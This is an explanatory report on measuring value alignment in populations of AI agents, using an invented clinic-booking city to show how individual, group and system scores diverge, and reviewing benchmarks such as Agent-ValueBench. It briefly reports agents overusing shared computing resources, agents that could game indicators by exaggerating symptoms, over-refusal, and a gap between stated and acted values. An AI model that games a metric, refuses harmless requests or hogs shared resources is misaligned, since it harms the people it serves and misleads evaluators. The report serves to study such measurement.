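# Measuring value alignment in populations of AI agents at individual, group and system level

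## AI agent populations, values and the three levels of measurement

Value alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts in line with human values such as safety, fairness and privacy. Researchers have mostly measured it one model at a time, by giving the model questions or tasks and comparing its answers with human judgments. But AI systems increasingly work alongside one another, sharing codebases and markets, reading one another's messages and competing for the same resources. Measuring whether each system respects human values does not establish whether the group does, and researchers have far fewer tools for measuring the group.

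### Agents and populations

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, called the harness, that lets it use tools, keep memory and act over many steps. An agent population is a set of agents whose actions or messages affect one another, whether or not one organisation runs them all. Two agents bidding for the same hotel room form a very small population. A commercial chatbot may hold millions of conversations at once, but these do not form a population as long as nothing in one conversation affects another.

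In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) define a "society" more narrowly than a population. Its agents must pursue their own or their users' objectives, operate under shared rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over time. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together do not qualify, because they all serve one goal. Lee and colleagues argue that no full agent society exists yet. The wider term "population" is more useful for measurement, because a small team of agents writing software can leak personal data just as a marketplace of thousands can.

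Agents are also more alike than people are. Agents with the same model, harness and information tend to act the same way. In a small example from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model began building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch with exactly the same name. If one agent makes a bad decision, many others are therefore likely to make it too.

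### Values, and what a score needs

*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 publications, defines values as a stable set of principles that guide behaviour and serve as norms for social life. It adds that people keep reinterpreting these principles in practice. Both claims are probably true, despite the slight tension between them. For example, nearly everyone endorses fairness, but people still disagree about what it requires.

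The survey separates value alignment from narrower aims such as following instructions, matching intentions and satisfying preferences. Suppose a patient tells an agent to get an appointment on Tuesday. The agent has followed the instruction if it gets one, but its value alignment depends on whether it lied to the clinic about the patient's symptoms to get it.

To score value alignment, an evaluator has to choose a value, a unit that receives the score, an indicator that stands for the value, and a standard that separates good results from bad. An indicator is an observable quantity with a defined unit of measurement, denominator, data source and time window. "The agents respect privacy" is too vague to be an indicator, but an evaluator could count the messages that disclose a diagnosis to an unauthorised recipient, per 1,000 messages in the agents' logs, in one week.

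Evaluators have to set the standard for alignment before they see the results. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) compares setting it afterwards to hindsight in negligence law. Without a prior standard, almost any harmful outcome can later be called "unintended", and misalignment becomes an explanation for every failure. Outcomes alone don't show whether a system is aligned, since an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

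Großmann doubts that "human values" can supply a fixed target, since values differ between groups, change over time and may shift under the influence of the AI systems themselves. He prefers McKinlay and colleagues' definition of value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". Alignment can still be measured under this definition, but a score only shows alignment with a stated target at a stated date, and both the target and the date may need updating.

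### A proposal without indicators

In their survey, Zeng and colleagues call for a multi-level evaluation system involving public and private bodies. Governments would set benchmarks for public safety, social equity and privacy, and industry organisations would write value standards for their sectors, providing external oversight. Firms and other developers would define the values that fit a particular application and configure them in the product. The system should reconcile these values and balance individual against collective interests when resources are limited. They identify continuous, affordable assessment as a task for future research.

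The proposal takes up a few paragraphs and names no indicators. It lists "social equity", for example, but gives governments no quantity to record, no threshold and no procedure for testing many agents together. Elsewhere the survey reviews the usual formats of value tests, from multiple-choice questions to free-text answers, and the usual ways of scoring them, such as accuracy or correlation with human ratings. These formats test how a model or an agent system responds to set questions. Zeng and colleagues recognise that agents also require simulations and tests of decisions in context, but they do not specify how to design such tests for a population.

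A search of the literature in late 2026 turned up no complete version of the system. It did turn up parts. *ValueFlow* (2026) measures how a shift in one agent's values spreads to others, and describes existing value benchmarks as mostly static tests of single agents. *Human Values Matter* (2026) places agents with different values in a simulated community and scores the community as well as its members. Its main measure is

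nAUP = (1/T) Σ N_t / N_0, summed over t = 1 to T,

where N_0 is the size of the community at the start, N_t its size at step t and T the number of steps. A community that keeps all its members throughout scores 1; one that shrinks to half its size at the first step and stays there scores 0.5. This is a real indicator at the scale of a whole population, but it tracks survival, and a community could keep every member while treating some of them very unfairly.

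Testing at AI companies lags behind even these experiments. For the Cooperative AI Foundation report *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) looked at system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. Apart from some basic multi-agent capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, the only multi-agent test he found was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

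### Value tiers and levels of measurement

The literature uses "multi-level" to refer both to where a value comes from and to what is scored, often without distinguishing the two. In this report, "value tier" means the origin of a value, and "level" means the unit that an evaluator scores.

Zeng and colleagues sort values into three tiers. The macro tier covers values that people share across cultures. Among other sources, the survey cites a study by Jobin and colleagues that identified eleven principles, including privacy, fairness and responsibility, in 84 sets of ethics guidelines. The meso tier covers national, cultural and industry values, such as the European Union's emphasis on legal protection of privacy, or the World Health Organization's call for governments to assess the safety and explainability of medical AI. The micro tier covers values specific to one organisation and its tasks,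 such as the AI principles of the drug company AstraZeneca. Higher tiers constrain lower ones. A general-purpose agent mainly has to satisfy the macro tier, whereas a specialised hospital system has to satisfy all three.

The three levels are individual (one agent), group (agents that interact directly) and system (the population, its rules and the people it affects). *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) points out that alignment research has worked only at the individual level for most of its history. The group and the system need separate scores because agents that behave impeccably towards one another can still make people outside the population worse off through the rules they work under.

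Zeng and colleagues mix the two meanings in their proposal. Harmonising macro, meso and micro values concerns tiers, while balancing the individual optimum against the collective one concerns levels. Other works use the same labels differently. In *Human Values Matter*, "macro" metrics describe the community and "micro" metrics describe the behaviour of agents, such as deception or power-seeking. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) uses micro, meso and macro for the individual, institutional and cultural scales of theories about values. A "macro fairness score" could therefore measure either how one agent applies a widely shared value or how a whole community fares.

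An earlier scheme can cause the same confusion. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, distinguish four levels (individual and familial, organisational, national, and global) that affect one another in both directions. In their example of social media moderation, a company that ranks posts by engagement serves its own profit but somewhat harms its users. It may comply with every relevant national regulation and still contribute to violence abroad, as in Myanmar. Hou and Green conclude that aligning one level while neglecting the others only moves the problem elsewhere.

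Each of their four levels specifies whose values count, so "individual" means a person who holds values, not an agent under test. Their organisational, national and global levels correspond roughly to the micro, meso and macro tiers of Zeng and colleagues. Their individual and familial level has no counterpart there, since Zeng and colleagues explicitly leave out individual values. This is a gap for some applications, where a preference such as a patient's wish for an evening appointment or a female doctor fits none of the three tiers.

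A value from any tier can apply to a unit at any level, so the three tiers and three levels form a grid of nine cells. The entries below concern agents that book clinic appointments in a fictional city.

| Value tier | Individual: one agent | Group: agents interacting directly | System: population, rules and people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro: shared across cultures | Fairness: does an agent treat two residents alike when only their ethnic origin differs? | | Fairness: do residents of both districts wait equally long? |
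| Meso: national, cultural or industry | | Privacy: when two agents swap appointments, do they share only the health data that national law allows? | |
| Micro: one organisation | | | |

Questions can also be asked for the empty cells. One about a clinic's house rule on missed appointments, for instance, would belong in the bottom row. Values at each level can be measured in different units, so it would be wrong to read the grid only along its diagonal, with macro values for the system and micro values for the single agent. In the top row, the same value is measured in two different units, and the answers can be opposite.

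### The clinic example

The invented city has two districts, north and south, with 5,000 residents each. Every resident needs one clinic appointment. Each of the 100 booking agents acts for 100 residents of one district, so 50 agents serve each district. The clinics offer 500 appointments a day for 20 days, which is exactly enough. They open all 20 days for booking at the same time and fill appointments in the order requests arrive.

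Every agent asks for the earliest free slots for its own residents and draws lots to decide which resident goes first. An evaluator tests each agent for fairness by changing a resident's name, sex or ethnic origin in the file and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. It never does, so all 100 agents pass.

The northern agents happen to have faster connections. In the extreme case, all their requests arrive before the first one from the south. Northern residents then get days 1 to 10 and wait 5.5 days on average, while southern residents get days 11 to 20 and wait 15.5 days on average. If the city had decided beforehand that the districts' average waits should differ by no more than two days, the system would fail, because they differ by 10. If the connection speeds were closer, the requests would overlap and the gap would shrink.

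Suppose the clinics collect all 10,000 requests and put them in random order instead of serving them as they arrive, and nothing else changes. The average wait in both districts is now about 10.5 days, give or take a few hours. The agents and their 100 test results are the same, but the gap between the districts has fallen from ten days to almost nothing. No formula that uses only the individual scores can therefore give the correct gap under both rules.

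The individual test should not require an agent to hold back for the sake of the other district, because doing so would serve its own residents badly for almost no gain in equity. If one northern agent let everyone else book first, its 100 residents would end up on the last day, and the gap would fall only from 10 days to 9.6. The agent also cannot know that it should hold back, since it can see its own residents and the free slots but not the waiting times in the south. The clinics or the city, however, can change the booking rule. Lee and colleagues discuss almost the same case, in which agents of well-resourced users monopolise appointment slots. The remedies they suggest, allocation caps and priority queues, would also be up to the platform provider.

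*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018), which predates language-model agents, formally supports this point. It shows that a system built from several scoring or classification algorithms is not necessarily fair, even if each component is fair in isolation. It also shows that a designer can combine seemingly unfair components into a fair system. So whether one agent passes or fails a test does not determine the system's score.

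Language-model agents have had similar problems with shared resources. In one run of an Anthropic experiment, agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that competed for a finite supply of computing power and kept overusing it even though they received reports on the system's state every round. Telling them to put the system's rules above their own task raised efficiency but did not eliminate the problem. A single decision may not look harmful when it is made. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a withdrawal that meets one agent's current demand becomes damaging when several others do the same and deplete the reserve. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) and *AI Organizations are More Effective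 but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) extend the finding to opinions and business decisions, although, as Großmann notes, neither study established that its agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

The agents in the clinic example never exchange messages, so an evaluator who checked their communications for collusion would find nothing, and a group score based on those messages would be as good as the individual scores. To find the gap, an evaluator must collect every resident's waiting time and district for all 100 agents over the same 20 days, then compare the average waits in the two districts. A pass mark for fairness doesn't include this data, and each agent's log contains only a hundredth of it.

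## Turning a principle into an indicator

An evaluator who compares average waits in the clinic example has already decided what fairness means there. Fairness is what social scientists call an unobservable construct, something they have to infer from things they can observe, such as waiting times or refusals. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair computer systems come from a mismatch between a construct and the quantity used to measure it. Few such quantities are established for agent populations. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), for example, presents designs for multi-agent systems that should support privacy, pluralism and fairness, but leaves the metrics for checking them to future work.

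### From a word to a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from political science. It starts with a background concept, the loose collection of meanings that people attach to a word such as "equity". Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to observable events. They then build a measurement instrument, such as a classifier or a set of instructions for human raters, and apply it to obtain measurements. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often skip the systematized concept, which makes it hard to know what they have measured.

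In the clinic example, the city would first have to define equity, which could mean equal waits for everyone or equal waits for people with equal medical need. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) classifies research papers by questions that the city would face too, including whose values count and whether those values can change over time. Suppose the city settles on equal waits in both districts.

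The next step is to split the concept into dimensions. Access to a clinic involves waiting, travel and the risk of being turned away. If the city measures only waiting, it should state in writing that it left out the other two. It then needs observable events that mark the start and end of the wait, in this case the opening of booking and the day a clinic sees the resident.

The evaluator can now define the quantity. An average wait is the total number of days that a district's residents waited, divided by the number of residents. The result depends on which residents are counted. Suppose the 1,000 southern residents with appointments on the last two days give up and never see a doctor. If the evaluator counts only completed appointments, the southern average falls from 15.5 days to 14.5, and the gap between the districts shrinks from 10 days to 9, even though the south is worse off.

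The time window can cause similar trouble. Jacobs and Wallach describe the British benefits system Universal Credit, which added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. The data source can also cause errors. An agent's log may show an appointment that the resident never attended, so the clinics' register is the better source for waiting times.

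The city then sets a threshold, such as the maximum gap of two days, and tests whether the indicator measures what it should.

Researchers often skip some of these steps. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are somewhat rough, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review excludes tests that companies released without peer review.

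A written definition can still be vague. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, converted published definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy into a structured format and compared them with definitions drafted by AI systems. One expert per concept scored the results from 1 to 5. All three versions for hate-based rhetoric, including the one based on published work, scored 1 for clarity. There were only two experts, and some of the vagueness may have come from the conversion. Still, researchers had already studied both concepts carefully, unlike most organisations' value statements.

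### Error and reliability

Even a physical quantity is hard to measure perfectly. Jacobs and Wallach write the nth measurement of a person's height as

ĥ_n = h + ε_n,

where h is the true height and ε_n is the error. If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many measurements approaches h. Systematic errors don't cancel out in this way. On dating websites, for example, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by a larger amount. Averaging a million profiles would still exaggerate the difference between the sexes. Likewise, if southern clinics enter every visit in their register a day late, the southern average will be a day too high regardless of how many residents the evaluator counts.

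Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience. A model that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have improved that much.

Evaluators can check reliability more easily with agents than with teachers, because they can rerun the same agents on the same files. But the results of a population run can differ even when the measure is reliable. If the gap between the districts is ten days in one run and two days in the next, both figures may be correct, because the connection speeds may have changed between runs.

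*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same concepts to language models that judge the output of other models. If such a judge tends to treat polite messages as harmless, its error is systematic, and giving it more messages to judge won't reduce it.

### Validity

A perfectly reliable indicator can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well an indicator measures the value it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and that establishing it requires several kinds of evidence. The weakest is face validity, which only means the numbers look plausible.

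Content validity requires that an indicator cover the relevant aspects of the construct and nothing else. American healthcare providers have used models to select patients for programmes meant to give extra care to those with the greatest needs, but many of the models predicted costs instead. Costs depend on access to care as well as health, and Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black. A city that inferred urgency from past clinic visits would make the same mistake, since residents who had struggled to get appointments would look healthy.

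The same case illustrates predictive validity, which is how well an indicator predicts related facts that were not used to build it. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the cost predictions with patients' actual health and found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. A closely related property is hypothesis validity, which is whether the measurements support what researchers already believe about the construct, for instance that people with lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health.

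An indicator has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it does not simply track a different construct. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both in 56 benchmarks by comparing how they ranked 53 models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, John and Maria both go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

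They also found that the scoring format predicted similarity between benchmarks better than the concept being measured did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge were especially similar. If an evaluator uses one judge for both privacy and fairness in an agent population, the two scores may therefore rise together because of the shared judge. Weak agreement is also ambiguous. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as safety may have several dimensions, in which case two good benchmarks could legitimately disagree.

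Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measurements. School districts used scores like Clifford's to decide which teachers to keep, and one scoring system consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white or poorer students. Jacobs and Wallach include such effects in validity because a measurement also shapes how people understand the construct, though some people would blame the policy rather than the measure. They conclude that nobody should use a measurement where it would compromise values worth upholding.

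### A specification sheet for urgent cases

A specification sheet records all these decisions before the evaluation begins. In the clinic example, the fictional city could define the principle "urgent cases are seen in time" to mean that a clinic sees every urgent resident by the end of day 3 (an invented limit). A resident is urgent if a nurse says so before booking opens, after reading the medical file and the resident's own description of the symptoms. The nurse doesn't know which agent acts for the resident. The definition leaves out the quality of treatment and any urgent condition that the nurse overlooks.

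Suppose that 400 residents are urgent, 200 in each district and four per agent. The agents now request appointments for their urgent residents first, instead of drawing lots among all their residents. The clinics have also added a channel for agents to swap appointments, and 300 non-urgent northern residents with appointments on days 1 to 3 have agreed to move their appointments.

| | Individual: one agent | Group: agents that can swap appointments | System: all clinics and residents |
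|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Urgent residents whose rating the agent passed on correctly and for whom it requested a slot before any non-urgent resident | Residents in the denominator who got a slot on days 1 to 3 through a swap | Urgent residents whom a clinic saw by the end of day 3 |
| Denominator | All urgent residents of the agent | Urgent residents with a first booking after day 3, where another agent's resident had an earlier slot and had agreed to move | All urgent residents, including those who gave up |
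| Data source | Agent's request log and nurses' ratings | Clinics' booking register, swap records and residents' consent forms | Clinics' attendance register and nurses' ratings |
| Time window | From the opening of booking to the agent's last request | From the close of booking to the end of day 3 | Days 1 to 3 |
| Threshold | 100% | 95% | 95% in each district |
| Result without swaps | 4 of 4 for every agent | 0 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

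The results in the last row assume, as before, that all northern requests arrive before the first southern one. If the northern agents send their requests at the same pace, their 200 urgent residents get appointments on day 1, and the 200 urgent southern residents get appointments on day 11. Every agent passes, but the group and the system fail. If the agents then arrange 150 swaps, the group score rises to 75% and the system score to 87.5%, which is still too low.

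The group denominator counts opportunities for a swap, not requests for one. If it counted requests, agents that never asked one another for help could not fail. When there are no opportunities for a swap, the evaluator should report that there were no cases, since a score of 100% would suggest that the agents had cooperated.

The booking rule that solved the equity problem makes this one worse. If the clinics put all 10,000 requests in random order, only 15% of residents get a slot on days 1 to 3, including about 60 of the 400 urgent residents before any swaps. Every agent still scores 100%, and a city that monitored only the gap between the districts would consider the rule a success.

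### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator records harm that has already occurred, while a leading indicator records a condition that tends to precede harm. The system indicator in the sheet is lagging, because by the time it shows 50%, 200 people have waited too long. But when booking closes, the clinics' register already shows 200 urgent residents with appointments on day 11. The number of these late appointments is a leading indicator that gives the clinics three days to act.

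Lagging indicators are usually closer to what people care about, but they are delayed and provide little information about rare harms. The number of serious accidents in a population of agents might stay at zero for months even as the conditions for one get worse.

A leading indicator is available sooner, but it needs evidence that it predicts the harm. In the example, the order in which an agent sends its requests gives no early warning of late treatment, since all 100 agents have perfect scores while half of the urgent residents wait too long. The number of late bookings is a much better predictor, because a late booking becomes a late appointment unless there is a swap or someone else cancels. The evaluator should check this link over several population runs.

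### When the indicator becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An indicator captures only part of a value, so people who want a better score can work on that part and neglect the rest. In the case of the teacher ratings, Jacobs and Wallach report that schools manipulated their scores and teachers "taught to the test".

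Something similar happens with AI benchmarks. Bean and colleagues explain that when developers keep trying to improve their scores on a popular benchmark, they select techniques that suit that benchmark. Its questions may also end up in the training data. On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, models scored significantly higher than on a new set of similar questions, probably because they had already encountered the old ones or something close to them. This means that part of the rise in scores over the years didn't come from better mathematics. It isn't a pure case of Goodhart's law, since test questions can end up in the training data even if developers act in good faith.

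In an agent population, the agents can also optimise for the indicator. If the booking agents could decide who is urgent, an agent trying to get urgent residents seen quickly would have a reason to exaggerate symptoms, so the sheet gives the decision to a nurse. The clinics could cheat as well, for instance by seeing urgent patients for two minutes each, and nothing in the sheet would reveal it.

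Evaluators can slow this process. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test questions secret, and an evaluator of agents could do the same with scenarios. Evaluators can also add an indicator that gets worse when someone games the first one. For example, a model can get a high score for refusals by turning down harmless requests too, so researchers introduced separate benchmarks for over-refusal. Desai and colleagues found that models with better refusal scores tended to do worse on these. In the clinic example, the city could also record the length of urgent appointments and the longest wait among non-urgent residents.

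### Who decides what the concept means

Experts have a strong claim to define "urgent" because they know which delays cause harm. A resident may not realise that a mild headache after a fall needs attention the same day. But medical knowledge doesn't settle how much longer everyone else should wait so that urgent cases can go first.

Zeng and colleagues want governments to set benchmarks of this kind. The best argument for this is that a regulator can impose the same definition on every clinic and developer, while a firm that defines its own indicator can pick one it already passes. Regulators also answer to the public, at least in a democracy, although they may be tempted to choose whichever indicator is easiest to inspect.

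The people affected often notice what others miss. Wallach and colleagues describe a real evaluation of demeaning text whose list of harmful patterns left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Affected people also have a stake in choices that look technical. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Critics objected that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Both claims could be true because they relied on different ideas of fairness, but the mathematics made it hard for defendants to see that there was a choice between those ideas.

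Affected people don't all want the same thing. Northern residents in the clinic example benefit from their fast connections and might well vote to keep the current rule. There is also little experience to draw on. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) found hardly any work on how to turn community members' knowledge into definitions for evaluating generative AI.

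Dividing the work is probably the most practical approach, and Wallach and colleagues' framework allows it. People can debate a definition without knowing how to build a classifier or read an agent's log. Residents of both districts could help decide what the city should promise, nurses could define urgency, and the city could set the threshold and be accountable for it. Residents might also raise questions that the sheet does not cover, such as whether an appointment on day 3 counts as "in time" if the clinic is across the city and there is no bus.

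## Scoring a single agent

In the clinic example, the evaluator tested each agent for fairness by changing a name in a file and checking whether the agent behaved differently. This test works when there is a clear standard, such as equal treatment. It can't show how much weight an agent gives to privacy, or what the agent does when protecting privacy slows it down. Researchers have three main instruments for studying those questions.

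The easiest method to run is a questionnaire, in which researchers ask a model how important privacy is. They can put the same questions to people and compare the answers, but a model can rate every value as extremely important. A written dilemma makes the model choose between values. Suppose a resident who urgently needs care has a late appointment, and another agent would probably give up an earlier one if it knew her diagnosis. Researchers ask the model whether the booking agent should disclose it. The answer shows which value the model puts first, but the question makes it obvious that privacy is at stake.

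In a working environment, the evaluator asks the agent to find the resident an earlier appointment and gives it her file and a way to message other agents. Afterwards the evaluator reads the log to see whether the agent shared her diagnosis. This method comes closest to real use, but someone has to build the environment and decide which actions count towards which value.

### Stated priorities

Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, gave language models questionnaires and written trade-offs. They reused a 2022 survey that Jakesch and colleagues had given to a representative sample of Americans and to 140 AI practitioners. They tested 23 models and examined most closely the eight that chose values most consistently, running each prompt 50 times.

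When the eight models had to pick the five most important of twelve values, they chose fairness in 99% of runs and privacy in 88%. Their top five matched the practitioners' exactly, while the American sample had performance in place of fairness. The models also had to trade one value against another in medical, banking, marketing and streaming settings. They consistently put safety ahead of human autonomy and transparency, but two Gemini Flash models and Microsoft's phi-4 gave no clear preference between fairness and privacy in more than half of their answers. An evaluator should record such answers as they are, because forcing a choice would make indecision look like a priority, and the choice might change on the next run.

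Yamani and colleagues then asked the eight models to rank written requirements for four applications, such as a glucose monitor for diabetics. Each requirement represented one of six values. A value's rank matched its rank in the earlier importance ratings in only 17.7% of cases and was within two places of it in 78%. Two random orderings of six values would produce about 17% and 67%. The models' importance ratings were therefore a poor guide to how they ranked the requirements.

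Most models didn't rate safety as extremely important in marketing or streaming, yet they gave safety requirements high priority in both areas. These answers may not conflict, since a specific requirement may describe a risk that the general question didn't raise. The models tested, including o1-preview and Gemini 1.5, are also old by now. Ranking requirements is still a written exercise, so researchers have to let the models act to compare their stated values with their behavior.

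### Agent-ValueBench

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) built *Agent-ValueBench*, which they describe as the first benchmark dedicated to the values of agents. It contains 4,335 tasks and 394 environments from 16 domains. Each environment is a small program that holds data and offers tools for reading and changing it. Each task sets two values against each other.

The values come from 28 value systems, mostly psychological inventories designed for people, with 332 dimensions in total. One covers the five moral foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Others measure personality traits or attitudes, such as extraversion or discomfort with ambiguity, which few people would call values. Only some of the dimensions would be useful to a city that wanted to know about public safety or equity.

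Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, wrote the tasks. Human psychologists then reviewed all 5,120 candidates, removed 785 and repaired or rewrote another 693. A task description must not name either value or mention a dilemma, and it must read like an ordinary work instruction. The conflict between the two values comes from circumstances such as a deadline or a shortage.

Each task has two reference trajectories, which are sequences of actions that complete the task while favouring one value or the other. Checkpoints along each trajectory mark the behaviour that reveals the value. DeepSeek V3.2 turned the checkpoints into a rubric for each task, and the psychologists proofread the rubrics. The same model then reads the tested agent's log and scores every rubric item 0 for no support, 1 for partial support or 2 for clear support. For each item, the rubric describes the behaviour that earns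 each score.

### Adherence and priority

Dong and colleagues calculate two measures from these item scores. Value adherence is how strongly an agent's actions conform to one value. For a single task and a single value, it is

A = R × Σ w_k y_k / (2 Σ w_k),

where y_k is the judge's score for item k, w_k is the weight of that item (from 1 to 5), and R is the top of the scale, here 10. The 2 in the denominator is the highest score an item can get, so an agent with full marks on every item scores 10. The agent's adherence to a value is its average over all tasks that involve this value.

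Suppose the clinic task above sets care against privacy, with two invented items for each. The agent looks for earlier appointments at once (weight 3, score 2) and follows up on some of its requests (weight 2, score 1), so its adherence to care is 10 × (3×2 + 2×1) / (2×5) = 8. It puts the diagnosis in its messages (weight 4, score 0) but contacts only agents with a suitable slot (weight 1, score 2), so its adherence to privacy is 10 × (4×0 + 1×2) / (2×5) = 2. If it scores 6 and 7 for privacy in two other tasks, its overall adherence to privacy is 5. The two scores within a task don't have to add up to 10, since an agent can serve both values well or both badly.

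Value priority is which of two values an agent favours when it cannot serve both. In the clinic task, care beats privacy by 8 to 2, which counts as one win for care. A tie gives each value half a win. To turn the wins into a ranking, Dong and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each value v a strength θ_v and assumes that

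P(v beats u) = θ_v / (θ_v + θ_u).

A fitting procedure then finds the strengths that best explain the observed wins. Suppose an agent faces 30 tasks for each pair of three values. Care beats privacy 20 to 10, privacy beats fairness 20 to 10, and care beats fairness 24 to 6. Strengths of 2 for care, 1 for privacy and 0.5 for fairness fit perfectly, because 2/(2+1) is two thirds, 1/(1+0.5) is two thirds and 2/(2+0.5) is four fifths. Only the ratios matter, so 4, 2 and 1 fit equally well. The model can represent only one ranking, so it fits badly if an agent's priorities are circular, such as care over privacy, privacy over fairness and fairness over care.

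Adherence and priority can rank values differently. On the Life Values Inventory, a list of 14 everyday values, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 6.8 on adherence for responsibility and 3.5 for health, but health ranked seventh in priority and responsibility ninth. Adherence depends partly on how hard the rubric items are, and priority depends on which value each one is compared with. Priority also ignores margins, so a win by 8 to 2 counts the same as a win by 5.1 to 5.

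### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, three psychologists scored 100 logs with the same rubrics, without seeing its scores or knowing which model they were reading about. The judge's adherence scores correlated with theirs at 0.91, and it gave the same score on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When they disagreed, the judge usually scored too high, giving a 2 where the psychologists gave a 1.

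The judge and the psychologists agreed on which value scored higher in 94.1% of cases, excluding cases where the psychologists' two scores differed by half a point or less. Including those cases, agreement was 88.5%. The second figure is more relevant to the priority ranking, which counts every difference, however small.

High agreement on a rubric shows that the judge applies it as a psychologist would, but the rubric itself could still be bad. In a separate test, six psychologists read 240 reference trajectories without labels, and the majority matched 95% of them to the intended value. So behaviour that scores well on the rubrics is at least recognisable to people who know the definitions. All of this evidence comes from the benchmark's developers.

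DeepSeek V3.2 is also one of the tested models, so it graded its own output. Its score didn't stand out on the Life Values Inventory, where it averaged 5.8 and the highest-scoring model averaged 5.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview similarly took a test that it had written.

### Answering and acting

Dong and colleagues turned their tasks into multiple-choice questions and gave them to four models without tools. This written format follows Shen and colleagues' *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) and Liu and colleagues' *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2026). The table shows how the models ranked the five moral foundations in each format. The last column, calculated from the published ranks, counts how many of the ten pairs of foundations changed order between the formats.

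| Model | Order when answering | Order when acting | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Care, fairness, loyalty, purity, authority | Loyalty, care, fairness, purity, authority | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Authority, care, loyalty, purity, fairness | Care, loyalty, fairness, purity, authority | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Care, fairness, loyalty, purity, authority | Fairness, authority, care, loyalty, purity | 4 |
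| GPT-5.4 | Loyalty, authority, care, fairness, purity | Fairness, loyalty, purity, authority, care | 5 |

The top value changed for all four models, and 16 of the 40 pairs switched order. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain this. When Dong and colleagues repeated agent runs, the rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.86, which means only about 7% of pairs switched order.

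The cause of the difference is less clear. The multiple-choice questions put the two courses of action side by side, while an agent at work has to notice the conflict itself. GPT-5.4 may have put care last because it preferred other values or because it overlooked somebody's distress in the data. The resident whose diagnosis leaks is harmed equally either way, but a developer would need to know the reason to fix the problem.

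Dong and colleagues also offer a theorem that a model and the agent built on it have identical values exactly when both ways of measuring produce the same distribution of evidence. This is close to a definition, and it does not establish whether real models differ from their agents. The argument that they do depends on the rankings, which cover four models and two value systems.

### Similar profiles

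The main experiment ran 14 models from ten families on ReAct, a simple harness in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The models' profiles had a lot in common. Care or loyalty ranked first among the moral foundations for 11 of the 14 models. Two Claude models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.5 ranked the foundations in exactly the same order, although three different companies developed them.

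Dong and colleagues also point to average adherence, which ranged only from 5.94 to 6.27 on the moral foundations. This is weaker evidence, because an average over five values can hide large differences on individual values. For example, Grok 4.20 scored 7.80 for authority, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 2.09. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 3.49 for care, compared with an average of 6.35 for all models.

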